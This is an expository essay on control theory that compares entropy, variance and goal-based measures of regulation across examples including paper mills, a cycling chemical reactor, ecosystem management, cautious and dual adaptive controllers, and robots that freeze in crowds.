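In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd wrote that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", though they called the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite. In 2004 they listed other criteria that a designer might prefer, including distance to a target point, energy consumption and divergence from a target distribution. They added that someone who wants to mix things might try to raise the entropy. Mixing fits poorly with the claim that control requires the ability to limit entropy, since a machine that stirs paint does its job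 by spreading the pigment out.

### Mixing narrow distributions

Adding a goal to the theorem is harder than it looks, because entropy and expected utility combine differently across cases. The town's department had to consider both of its states together to minimize entropy, because several narrow distributions can combine into a wide one. It could consider each state separately to maximize expected utility.

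Suppose a ferry sails on equal numbers of clear and foggy days. In fog it drifts and lands at the north pier or the south pier with equal probability. On clear days the captain can steer to the central pier, where the passengers want to go, or let the ferry drift as it does in fog.

| Policy on clear days | North, central, south | Entropy on clear days | Overall entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer to the central pier | 25%, 50%, 25% | 0 | 1.5 |
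| Drift | 50%, 0%, 50% | 1 | 1 |

Steering makes the landing place certain on clear days but less predictable overall, because it adds a third pier to the list. A captain who wanted to minimize entropy would drift in all weathers. The chain rule shows where the extra entropy comes from. If X is the observation, here the weather, then

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(Z;X)

Choosing the most predictable action for each observation minimizes only the first term. The second term is the information the outcome carries about the observation. Steering lowers the first term from 1 bit to 0.5 but raises the second from 0 to 1, because anyone who sees the ferry at the central pier knows the day was clear.

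Wentworth had been unsure whether his theorem about partly informed controllers would still hold if they minimized entropy instead of maximizing utility. Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that it does, even when the outcome is partly random, as it is for the ferry. Suppose that after some observation the controller sometimes takes action r1 and sometimes r2, and hold its behaviour after every other observation fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of two distributions, one from always taking r1 after that observation and one from always taking r2. A mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. So at least one of the two consistent controllers produces entropy no higher than the random one does, and strictly lower unless both actions lead to the same overall distribution.

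As in Wentworth's version, the simplest optimal controller bases its actions only on the probabilities of the possible states given an observation. But it may make little use of those probabilities, since the captain who always drifts also satisfies the theorem.

### Where the information term disappears

Cross-entropy with a fixed target distribution includes a goal, unlike entropy, so it is a natural replacement for entropy in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. The proof still works with this replacement, but the information term disappears. *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected utility as a question for further research.

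In the original proof, that term comes from H(S) − H(S|R), the amount by which sorting the states by the controller's action lowers their average entropy. Cross-entropy is an average in which each state contributes a fixed number, −log₂ q(s). Sorting these numbers into groups doesn't change their overall average, so the corresponding difference is zero. Therefore, no policy can improve the cross-entropy by more than the best blind policy does from the best starting distribution.

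The bound on success rates is true but nearly useless, because it compares a controller with the best a blind one could do from any starting distribution. Suppose a burglar has one try at a safe. A blind burglar does best when the combination is always 123456 and he always tries 123456. He then succeeds every time, and no one can do better, so the bound never shows that a successful burglar knew anything. Entropy avoids this problem because a system that always starts in the same state has no entropy to remove, whereas a safe with a known combination still has to be opened.

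The information term comes back, in a weaker form, if the starting distribution stays fixed. Compare the controller with a blind copy that takes each action equally often but ignores the state. The two expected utilities are averages of the same numbers, with weights p(s,r) for the controller and p(s)p(r) for its copy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far apart those weights can be when the mutual information is small. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the controller beats its copy by g, then

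I(S;R) ≥ (2/ln 2) g² ≈ 2.9 g²

If the safe has only two possible combinations, equally likely, a burglar who always opens it on the first try beats the blind copy by 0.5. The bound then implies that the burglar has at least 0.72 bits of information, while the true figure is 1 bit. This bound measures success as well as predictability, but not how much the controller contributes. A town department that sends its crew out every day acts exactly as its blind copy would, so its advantage g is zero, even though its streets are clean on 80% of days.

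In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) note that Touchette and Lloyd's result covers only entropy reduction in a single step. They consider rewards that build up over time, and measure information about how the environment works rather than about its current state. Their environment has n states and m actions, so mⁿ policies assign one action to each state. At the outset, every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely environment where another is best, so each policy is equally likely to be best. Learning which policy is best therefore provides n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions.

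The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. A policy that is optimal for filling streets with garbage carries as much information as one that is optimal for cleaning them. Taking the same action in every state is also one of the mⁿ policies, and learning that it is optimal provides the same 20 bits. An observer gains that information by learning that the policy is optimal, but the controller may have gathered none of it.

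### Staying inside a goal set

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines regulation in terms of a goal instead of a score. It treats the controller and its environment as one system that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The goal set contains the joint states that count as good, such as all those in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The controller is a good regulator if some non-empty subset of the goal set is forward-closed, which means that the system never leaves it once inside.

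A room that stays at 350°F is also in a forward-closed set, but that set lies outside the goal set, so staying there is not success. Doing nothing counts as success only if the system can stay in the goal set by itself. This condition can be easy to meet, because one suitable starting state is enough. A thermostat that does nothing counts as successful if there is some starting condition, however rare, from which the room stays comfortable without heating. Like Conant and Ashby's original goal-set definition, this one treats success as all-or-nothing.

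Virgo and colleagues use this definition to derive their own version of the claim that a good regulator has a model. Each state of the controller has a list of the environment states that can occur with it inside the forward-closed set, and an observer can interpret that list as what the controller believes about its environment. Forward closure guarantees that, as the controller acts and senses, its new list includes every possibility that a careful reasoner couldn't have ruled out. Because the whole set lies inside the goal set, the goal is met in every possibility on the list. Virgo and colleagues prove that a controller is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way.

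The model may be trivial, as in their example of a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it has only one list, of the situations in which the door is open and will stay open, and this "belief" never changes. They would expect a detective's list, by contrast, to shrink as the clues come in. They don't think the theorem means anyone has to take the doorstop's beliefs seriously, and they stress that the observer chooses both the goal and the interpretation.

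A doorstop in front of a door that would have stayed open anyway passes Touchette and Lloyd's test, and so does one that is holding a heavy door open. Their theorem doesn't distinguish between the two because neither doorstop has any information about its door. The simplest way to find out whether a doorstop is holding its door open is to remove it and see whether the door closes.

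## What is lost when a process is held steady?

Engineers can run the doorstop test on a factory controller by switching it off and measuring how much more the product varies. A good minimum-variance controller passes easily, because the product varies much more without it. Low variance is worth money here only because someone has already chosen the level to hold the product at.

### Removing the predictable part

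Consider a process in which most of each deviation persists into the next step:

y(t+1) = 0.9y(t) + u(t) + e(t+1)

Here y is some measure of the product, u is the controller's action, and e is a new random shock at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the controller does nothing, old shocks fade by only a tenth per step, so they accumulate. In the long run the variance V of y satisfies V = 0.81V + 1, so V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26.

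At time t the controller can compute 0.9y(t) but cannot predict e(t+1). Choosing u = −0.9y cancels the first term, which leaves y(t+1) = e(t+1) and a variance of 1. No controller can do better, because any further adjustment is independent of the next shock and can only increase the variance. Åström (2020), in *Adaptive Control*, derives the rule for a more general process and notes that the remaining error equals the error in predicting y one step ahead. If the action takes effect one step later, the controller has to predict two steps ahead, and the lowest achievable variance rises to 1.81.

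Idling is not optimal for this process. But, as with the thermostats, the engineer can change the level of y by adding a constant to u, without affecting the variance. Suppose the engineer wants y to stay at 50.

| Control law | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error around 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 2505.26 |
| u = −0.9y | 0 | 1 | 2501 |
| u = 5 | 50 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| u = 50 − 0.9y | 50 | 1 | 1 |

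The second and fourth laws tie for first when ranked by variance. The third law, a blind policy, is far better than the second. The name "minimum variance" is slightly misleading because Åström's derivation minimizes the average of y², which already includes a set point of zero.

The rule also needs the number 0.9, which somebody has to measure. The self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed in the early 1970s, estimates such numbers while it runs and acts as if the estimates were correct. Shocks that are correlated over time ought to bias the estimates, yet simulations in 1970 settled on the minimum-variance rule anyway, a result that Åström still calls very surprising. Goodwin, Ramage and Caines proved convergence in 1980, on the assumption that the engineer knows the delay and the direction in which the input acts, among other things. (A controller that is very unsure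 how strongly its input acts may behave quite differently.)

### Why factories pay for low variance

Minimum-variance control grew out of a project at the Billerud paper mill in Sweden, where IBM and the mill spent about 40 person-years in the mid-1960s putting a paper machine under computer control. The computer regulated the paper's moisture and basis weight (weight per square metre). According to Åström, improvements of 1% were very valuable.

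Steadier paper is valuable because it lets the mill lower its set point. Suppose customers reject paper lighter than 100 grams per square metre, and the mill can tolerate about 2% rejects. The mill then has to aim two standard deviations above the limit. With a variance of 5.26, the standard deviation is 2.29, so the mill aims at 104.6 grams. With a variance of 1, it can aim at 102 grams and use 2.5% less fibre.

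The saving depends on someone lowering the set point. If the mill keeps aiming at 104.6 grams, the better controller nearly eliminates rejects but saves no fibre.

In 1973 engineers connected an ore crusher in Kiruna, Sweden, to a self-tuning regulator. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kW and production rose by 15%. Both figures measure the crusher's operating level, which is what mine operators care about.

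### Entropy for errors that aren't Gaussian

Mean and variance describe a Gaussian error completely, but many industrial disturbances are not Gaussian. Hong Wang therefore proposed minimizing entropy instead of variance in *Minimum entropy control of non-Gaussian dynamic stochastic systems* (2002). Yue and Wang applied the idea to the tracking error, the gap between the output and its target, in *Minimum entropy control of closed-loop tracking errors for dynamic stochastic systems*. For a linear process with Gaussian noise, their method reduces to minimum-variance control.

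For the process above, u = −0.9y is still optimal when we minimize entropy instead of variance, even if the shocks are not Gaussian, because adding an independent random quantity to a shock never lowers its entropy. The choice of score matters when the action changes the shape of the error distribution. For example, a bottling machine might have one setting that gives Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 ml, and another that is ten times as precise for 99% of bottles but overfills or underfills the remaining 1% by about 20 ml. The second setting has four times the variance, but its entropy is about 3.2 bits lower. Which setting is better depends on the cost of a badly filled bottle, which neither score includes.

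The mean squared error from a fixed target depends on how far the outputs are from that target, but the entropy of the error does not, because subtracting the target from every output shifts the distribution without changing its shape.

The same blindness affects machine learning. Deniz Erdogmus and José Príncipe developed the minimum error entropy criterion for training adaptive systems such as neural networks. Their method estimates a relative of Shannon's entropy from n observed errors as

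−log [(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ G(eᵢ − eⱼ)]

where G is a bell-shaped curve that is highest at zero. The score improves as the errors cluster together. Since only differences between errors enter the formula, adding 40 to every prediction changes nothing. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *An Error-Entropy Minimization Algorithm for Tracking Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, brought similar bell-curve estimates into control, for systems in which the statistics of the noise are unknown.

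For a trained model the repair is simple. *Revisiting the Robustness of the Minimum Error Entropy Criterion* (2023) warns that predictions may still be off by a constant after the error entropy has reached its minimum. The remedy is to average the differences between the true values and the predictions,

b = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

and add b to every later prediction. This works, but it has an awkward side. One attraction of error entropy is that a few wild data points hardly affect it, whereas they can affect an average a great deal. Among 100 data points, one that is wrong by 1,000 shifts b by 10. The median of the differences would be safer if such points are likely.

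In control, a designer can add a penalty on the squared distance between the mean and the target. *Data-driven Minimum Entropy Control for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems using the Cumulant-Generating Function* considers it a disadvantage of entropy control that the mean must be handled separately, and replaces entropy with the shape of the cumulant-generating function, K(s) = ln E[exp(sY)]. At s = 0, the slope of K is the mean of Y and its second derivative is the variance, so K retains the information about the mean that entropy discards.

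All these repairs treat the average and the spread as separate problems. They are separate in a linear process with additive noise, as the table of control laws shows, but in a nonlinear process fluctuation can change the average.

### A reactor that does better by cycling

The chemical industry commonly uses model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses a model to calculate a series of actions over some horizon, takes the first action, and repeats the calculation. Usually, one program finds the steady state with the lowest operating cost, and a second penalizes any distance from it. Economic model predictive control drops this division and minimizes the operating cost directly.

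Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings (2012), in *On average performance and stability of economic model predictive control*, proved that the average cost of such a controller is never worse than that of the best steady state. The proof that Rawlings (2022), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, gives is short. Every plan has to end at the best steady state. After taking one step, the controller could keep the rest of its plan and add one step of waiting there. Replanning can only improve on that, so

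V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x,u) + ℓₛ

where V is the cost of the best plan from a given state, x⁺ is the next state, ℓ(x,u) is the cost of the step just taken, and ℓₛ is the cost per step at the steady state. Add this up over T steps and divide by T. The contribution of V vanishes as T grows, and what remains is that the average of ℓ is at most ℓₛ.

If a process is linear and its cost and limits are convex, letting it fluctuate can't give a lower average cost than holding it at the best steady state. Over a long bounded run, the average state and average action form a steady state, and because the cost is convex, the cost there is no higher than the run's average cost. This may be why profitable fluctuation seems so odd to people who learned from linear examples.

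Angeli, Amrit and Rawlings, in *Enforcing Convergence in Nonlinear Economic MPC*, work through a chemical reactor in which the average can be strictly better. A raw material R flows in steadily and turns either into a product P₁, which the operator wants, or into waste. In dimensionless units, x₁ is the concentration of R, x₂ that of P₁, x₃ is the temperature, and u is the heating, which must stay between 0.049 and 0.449:

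dx₁/dt = 1 − 10⁴x₁²exp(−1/x₃) − 400x₁exp(−0.55/x₃) − x₁

dx₂/dt = 10⁴x₁²exp(−1/x₃) − x₂

dx₃/dt = u − x₃

In the best steady state, u is 0.1491, x₁ is 0.0832 and x₂ is 0.0846. About 8.5% of the incoming material becomes product, 8.3% leaves unreacted, and the other 83% becomes waste.

The equations suggest that cycling helps by letting R accumulate while the reactor is cool and then heating it. The rate at which P₁ forms divided by the rate at which waste forms is 25x₁exp(−0.45/x₃), which rises with both the concentration of R and the temperature. A steady reactor cannot have much of both, because a hot reactor uses up its R.

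Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller (2017), in *Economic model predictive control*, looked for the best repeating cycle between 5 and 20 time units long and found one lasting about 11.4. The average concentration of P₁ over that cycle is 0.0954, 13% higher than at the best steady state.

Angeli and colleagues started their economic controller from three different states, and each time it switched the heating between its limits and never settled. They then made it settle in several ways, including a penalty on changes in the heating, a penalty on the heating's distance from 0.1491, and what they call a zero variance constraint. This constraint requires the long-run average squared distance from the best steady state to be zero, so despite its name it does contain a goal. All of these methods lost the benefit of cycling, because any run that settles at the steady state averages 0.0846 in the end.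 Holding the reactor steady yields about 11% less product than the best cycle.

### When steady operation is best

There is a general condition, called dissipativity, under which nothing beats the best steady state. It requires a function λ of the state, never negative, such that every allowed step satisfies

λ(x⁺) − λ(x) ≤ ℓ(x,u) − ℓₛ

λ is like savings. When a step costs less than the steady state, the right side is negative, so λ must fall by at least the difference. Because λ can't fall below zero, a controller can't keep beating the steady state forever. Summing over T steps and dividing by T shows that the long-run average cost is at least ℓₛ.

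Faulwasser and colleagues explain that the converse also holds if the controller can steer the system to and from the steady state. In that case, a suitable λ exists whenever steady operation is optimal. No such λ exists for the cycling reactor, because each cycle brings the reactor back to its starting state. λ would then have to return to its starting value even though the cycle had performed better than steady operation.

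The slides by Faulwasser and colleagues also include another reactor, which satisfies the strict form of the condition. It makes a product B that can react further into waste. The economic controller settles at this reactor's best steady state even though its objective doesn't reward steadiness. It seems better to optimize for the goal directly, because that produces steadiness when steadiness serves the goal, while a steadiness score hides the loss when it doesn't.

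The theory is no longer limited to a single steady state. Zanon, Grüne and Diehl (2015), in *Periodic optimal control, dissipativity and MPC*, extended dissipativity to cycles, and *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) includes steady operation as a cycle of length one. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) extends the stability results to a set of equally good steady states. When a reactor follows a regular cycle, a model given the time could predict its state, but variance around an overall mean still penalizes all of that regular movement.

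There are still good reasons to want a steady plant. Rawlings mentions equipment that was never meant for strongly unsteady operation and operators who are reluctant to accept it. Angeli and colleagues accept cycling mainly where the plant can store its output and dispatch it later. A designer can include these concerns in ℓ. A penalty on changes in the reactor's heating does this, and if wear is expensive enough, the best policy is to hold the reactor steady.

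Letting a process fluctuate also saves money when prices change. Rawlings simulated a building whose temperature had to stay within fixed bounds while the price of electricity varied over the day. A controller that tracked the best daily cycle had a cost of 167.4. An economic controller that used the same cycle only as the end point of its plans had a cost of 161.5, or 3.5% less. At Stanford University, an economic controller has run the campus heating and cooling plant since 2015, with operating costs 10% to 15% below what the best team of trained operators achieved. This is impressive evidence for optimizing cost directly, but it doesn't isolate the value of fluctuation, because the operators weren't holding everything constant either.

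### Smoothing an ecosystem

The reactor can switch between cycling and steady operation at any time, but an ecosystem that crosses a threshold may not return to its earlier state. Holding an ecosystem steady over a few years can make it more likely to cross a threshold.

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) simulates three ecosystems that each have a desirable state and a degraded one. It compares ordinary management with management that also reduces variation over periods of a few years.

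| Model | What managers smooth | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mendota, Wisconsin | Phosphorus from a point source such as a sewage plant | The lake leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load |
| Fish population | Environmental shocks, or the catch itself | The population collapses at a lower harvest rate |
| Semiarid rangeland | Grass, by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants | Grass gives way to woodland at a lower cattle density |

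Without random shocks, the model lake stays clear at phosphorus loads below 1.47 grams per square metre per year. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water, and above 1.84 the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. The simulated plant operator keeps the average load the same but discharges a little more or less at times to offset recent shocks. This reduces variation in the water on timescales shorter than about six years but increases it on longer ones, and the lake then spends less time in its clear state.

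Slow variation is dangerous because shocks in the same direction add up. In a simplified example, if yearly shocks have a variance of 1 and are independent, their ten-year total has a variance of 10. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.8, the typical change from one year to the next is less than half as large, so the record looks smoother, but the ten-year total has a variance of 54. A lake or fish stock that accumulates shocks is much more likely to cross a threshold when those shocks are correlated.

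Carpenter and colleagues compare this to the waterbed effect in linear control, where reducing variance at some frequencies raises it at others. Their claim that the variance doesn't disappear and only changes timescale is too strong, because the linear law they cite fixes only the average logarithm of the variance over all frequencies, and the total variance can still fall. For example, the controller u = −0.9y divides the variance of the slowest swings by 100 and multiplies that of the fastest by about 3.6. The average logarithm stays the same, but the total variance falls from 5.26 to 1.

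The paper-machine controller therefore flattens the spectrum, reducing slow swings and increasing fast ones, while the simulated ecosystem managers do the reverse. Carpenter and colleagues also tried the flattening policy on the simulated rangeland, and grass stayed abundant at every cattle density they tested, although it varied more in the short term. So the simulations are evidence against minimizing variance over a few years, but not against low variance in general.

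In one version of the fish model, smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average harvest, which adds a second cause of collapse. The lake and the version with smoothed shocks are better tests of the effect of smoothing, because the managers changed only the timing of the variation.

Holling and Meffe (1996) made the general argument earlier, in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*. They argued that control often succeeds at first, but reduces natural variation and leaves the system more vulnerable to outside shocks. They blamed the assumption that a problem is "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple, and generally linear", which is roughly what a minimum-variance controller assumes. Their proposed "Golden Rule" was that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation to preserve resilience, the capacity to absorb disturbance.

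*The Pathology of Command and Control* fairly objects that even this tradition's founding works state the theory informally and inconsistently, so researchers can't be sure what they are testing. The 2015 simulations avoid that problem for one narrow claim about variance and thresholds, but they provide little evidence about centralized government agencies, which the wider theory also covers. *Should I stay or should I go?* reports a similar trade-off between reducing variance and keeping a large safe operating space for human foragers who move between habitats, but this result also comes from a model, not from fieldwork.

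In *Embrace the chaos*, a university press release by Hinterthuer (2015), Carpenter put the conclusion more boldly: "When we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse." The simulations support this for the kind of smoothing tested, but Carpenter and colleagues describe their models as a limited family.

They list several other ways smoothing can do harm, drawn from earlier studies rather than their own simulations. Moderate stress can build tolerance, so an ecosystem that never experiences any may cope badly with a new disturbance. Institutions can also become too specialized. In the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, farmers irrigating high-value crops adapted well to ordinary fluctuations in markets and climate, while salt built up in the groundwater and brought the whole region close to a threshold.

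Holding an ecosystem steady also deprives its managers of information. Variance usually rises steeply as an ecosystem approaches a threshold, so managers who suppress it lose a warning that the threshold is near. They also lose the chance to learn how the ecosystem responds to different conditions. If they keep a fishery's catch the same every year, they never find out what a larger or smaller catch would do.

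## Why does a cautious controller stop acting?

A controller can nearly stop acting even when it is pursuing the right target. If its estimate of what its actions do is uncertain, the best action for the next step may be close to nothing. Such a small action reveals little about the effects of acting, so the estimate stays uncertain. A fishery manager who never varies the catch also learns little about its effects, but that manager chose to keep the catch constant.

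### The arithmetic of caution

Consider a process in which every past shock persists:

y(t+1) = y(t) + bu(t) + e(t+1)

As before, u is the action and e is a random shock with variance 1. The output y should stay at zero, and the gain b is how far one unit of action moves it. A controller that knew b could use minimum-variance control, u = −y/b, and leave only the new shock. Suppose it has only an estimate b̂, with variance P. Then

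E[y(t+1)²] = (y + b̂u)² + Pu² + 1

The first term is the squared mean of the next output, and the other two are its variance. Acting moves the mean towards zero but adds Pu² to the variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives b̂(y + b̂u) + Pu = 0, so the best action is

u = −b̂y / (b̂² + P)

Engineers call this cautious control. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026) derives it for a more general process and contrasts it with certainty-equivalent control. Certainty-equivalent control, like the self-tuning regulator, treats the estimate as the truth and uses u = −y/b̂. With b̂ = 1 and y = 10, the certainty-equivalent action is always −10, and the expected squared outputs are as follows.

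| P | Cautious action | Result of cautious action | Result of certainty-equivalent action | Result of no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | −5 | 51 | 101 | 101 |
| 9 | −1 | 91 | 901 | 101 |

When P is 9, acting on the estimate is about nine times as bad as doing nothing, so caution is sensible for a single step. But the cautious action achieves little, since the expected output afterward is still 9.

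If only variance counted, the best action would be zero for any P above zero. Over one step, a cautious controller never does worse than an idle one on squared error, but it does hardly any better when its estimate is poor enough.

Economists know the same formula from William Brainard's *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967). Suppose inflation is 2 points too high, and a central bank estimates that each 1-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Closing the whole gap would take a rise of 4 points, but under Brainard's rule the bank would raise the rate by only 2. A stronger response may be best if the policy's effect is correlated with other shocks to the economy. Brainard's problem covers a single decision, so the bank has no later decision in which to use what it learns.

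### How the controller turns itself off

Over many steps, caution has a cost that the one-step formula leaves out. The controller learns about b by watching how the output changes, and that change is bu + e. If u is small, almost all of the change is shock. When the uncertainty is Gaussian, one observation reduces the variance of the estimate from P to P/(1 + Pu²). If b also drifts by a random amount with variance 0.05 at each step, the variance going into the next step is

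P/(1 + Pu²) + 0.05

Suppose b̂ = 0.1, y = 1 and P = 1. The cautious action is −0.1/1.01, or about −0.099. Observing the result lowers P to 0.99, but the drift then raises it to 1.04, so the gain estimate is more uncertain than it was before the controller acted. If the estimate and the output stay where they are, the next action will be about −0.095, and the one after that will be smaller still. This is the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971).

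In this example, learning removes 0.01 from the variance while drift adds 0.05. The output would have to reach about 2.3 before the cautious action was large enough for learning to offset the drift. Turn-off of this kind can be temporary, because the process accumulates its shocks. An uncorrected output will eventually reach that level, and the controller may then start acting again.

The controller stops acting permanently if b̂ is exactly zero. The formula then gives u = 0 for any output, however large, and a controller that never acts gets no evidence to change its estimate. The estimate can be zero even if the action isn't useless, since zero is also the right average for someone who knows that the action is powerful but has no idea whether it pushes the output up or down.

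Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits processes with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not ones that vary more generally. Constant parameters do help, since P cannot rise without drift, but the controller can still turn off. Mookerjee and Bar-Shalom (1989), in *An adaptive dual controller for a MIMO-ARMA system*, simulated a process with constant unknown parameters, and the cautious controller turned off in many runs and learned very slowly. A controller that looked two steps ahead instead of one avoided both problems.

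### Acting in order to learn

Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that an action both moves the output and reveals something about the process. He called a controller that takes both effects into account a dual controller. It may act more strongly than the current error warrants because the information gained will improve later control enough to justify the extra action, which engineers call probing.

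In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) tested this on a process with only two actions to choose. A constant push moves the output away from zero at each step, and the objective penalizes squared outputs and, by a small amount, squared actions. In one of their seven cases, the gain has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.5, so it is unknown which way an action will move the output.

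Four of the five rules they compared with the optimum did nothing in this case, at an average cost of 24.10. Two of those four were supposed to allow for learning. The fifth, Bar-Shalom and Tse's own probing rule, started with an action of 2.40 and had a cost of 18.70. The best first action they found was 1.67, with a cost of 17.60, which is 27% lower than the cost of doing nothing. The gain is equally likely to be positive or negative, so pushing in either direction would have done equally well. The first push is no use as a correction, but it lowers the cost by showing which way to push next.

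In the other six cases the estimate wasn't zero, and a rule that allowed for uncertainty but ignored future learning beat the probing rule by 0.6% to 8%. Bar-Shalom and Tse attribute this partly to the short horizon, which leaves little time to use new information, and partly to what they call accidental learning. A cautious controller with a nonzero estimate still acts a little, and those actions produce some information even though they aren't chosen for that purpose.

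In principle, the controller can calculate the best mixture of caution and probing exactly by working backwards from the last step. The cautious action is optimal on that step because there is no later decision to inform. On the step before, the controller minimizes the expected loss from that step plus the expected loss from the last one, which depends on what it will have learned by then. It continues this way back to the first step. This is difficult because the controller must repeat the calculation for every combination of output, estimate and variance that might arise.

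For the process above, that means three numbers, y, b̂ and P, which a computer can handle on a grid. Four unknown parameters require four estimates and ten variances and covariances. A grid with only ten values of each would have 10¹⁴ points, before counting any past outputs or actions. In *Adaptive dual control*, Wittenmark (2002) therefore calls the exact problem computationally intractable and recommends approximations, many of which add some probing to a cautious controller.

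Ritschel lists several ways to add it. The designer can set a minimum size for the action, put a ceiling on the uncertainty, inject a test signal, or add a term to the cost that rewards learning. Królikowski and Horla, in *Dual Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Amplitude-Constrained Systems*, describe a version of the last method that subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from the cost. It is an odd-looking repair, because it pays the controller for being wrong about what will happen, whereas a controller paid only for accurate predictions would stay idle here (as some agents trained to minimize surprise do). For the process above, the best action becomes

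u = −b̂y / (b̂² + (1 − λ)P)

The table uses the same numbers as before: b̂ = 0.1, y = 1 and P = 1.

| Rule | Action | Expected squared output | P at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Cautious (λ = 0) | −0.10 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
| λ = 0.9 | −0.91 | 2.65 | 0.60 |
| λ = 0.98 | −3.33 | 12.56 | 0.13 |
| Certainty-equivalent (λ = 1) | −10 | 101 | 0.06 |

The cautious controller barely differs from an idle one. Setting λ to 0.9 adds 0.66 to the immediate loss and nearly halves the uncertainty. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.98 adds far more, which fits Królikowski and Horla's finding that the method is quite sensitive to λ. If b̂ is exactly zero, the action is still zero for any λ below 1, so this reward can't restart a controller that has stopped completely, though a minimum action or a test signal can.

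### Does probing help in practice?

Helicopter simulations are a good test because the relation between control and vibration is uncertain and may change in flight. The controller makes small, rapid changes to the rotor blades' pitch to cancel the vibration, and estimates the effect of those changes as it goes. If it turns off, the helicopter vibrates as though it had no controller.

Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated a simplified linear version of this problem with constant unknown parameters. The cautious controller often turned off, but their dual controller did not. The dual controller also performed better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalent controllers, by statistically significant margins. An earlier NASA study, *An investigation of adaptive controllers for helicopter vibration*, found that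 caution sometimes gave unacceptable results and that a dual controller did much better on a simple example with one control.

Leyland (1992), in *Comparison of Three Controllers Applied to Helicopter Vibration*, found nearly the opposite. Leyland generated the relation between six pitch controls and twelve measures of vibration at random and let it change with each turn of the rotor. With few exceptions, the certainty-equivalent controller reduced vibration the most and was the most reliable. The cautious and dual controllers generally matched it only when Leyland shrank their extra terms towards zero, which turns them into the certainty-equivalent controller.

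This result is less damaging to dual control than it looks. Leyland's controllers used one set of variances for all twelve measures of vibration, although the random model made the twelve independent, and Leyland suspected that this was part of the problem. Caution and probing both depend on P, so they can easily do harm if P is wrong. The standard runs also involved little uncertainty, because the initial estimates were within 0.001 of true values that ranged up to about 0.03. But the two more elaborate controllers didn't rescue the runs with very poor initial estimates either, where one would hope to see them help. An earlier study by Davis, which Leyland was following up, used a detailed helicopter simulation and found that none of the three controllers was clearly best.

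Results elsewhere are just as mixed. In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) trained a small network to approximate the optimal dual controller for the process used in this section, with a gain that changes over time. The network performed much better than the cautious and certainty-equivalent controllers. Królikowski and Horla found that most of their dual controllers performed about as well as certainty equivalence. Their simulated process had constant parameters and a target that kept jumping between 3 and −3, so any controller that followed the target had to make large moves, from which it would have learned the gain anyway.

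Probing therefore seems most useful when the gain drifts or its sign is unknown, and when ordinary operation doesn't already require large actions. A controller that holds an output steady meets the last condition, because it has little to correct when it succeeds.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot crossing a busy room also has to act on uncertain predictions. It forecasts where each person will walk and rejects any path with too high a risk of collision. The forecasts get less accurate further ahead. If the robot knows a walker's velocity only to within half a metre per second, it can predict her position to within half a metre after one second, but only to within 5 metres after ten. With several walkers in a small room, their possible positions soon cover the floor. The robot then judges every path unsafe and stops or makes needless evasive moves. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman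 and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem.

Trautman and Krause argued that freezing has little to do with uncertainty about individual walkers, so more accurate forecasts would not prevent it. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the example of people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder. Even with a perfect forecast of each person's path, the robot would find no gap between them, though they would move apart to let it through. The planner's error is to assume that people will ignore the robot. This is more like setting the gain b to zero with no uncertainty than like having an uncertain estimate of b, so reducing P would not correct it.

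"Little to do with" is somewhat too strong, since Trautman also shows that limiting uncertainty works well in sparse crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) names both causes, growing uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation.

Trautman and Krause's alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It makes a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then multiplies the forecasts together with a factor that is small whenever two paths come close at the same moment. The most probable combinations of paths are then those in which everyone changes course slightly to make room. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

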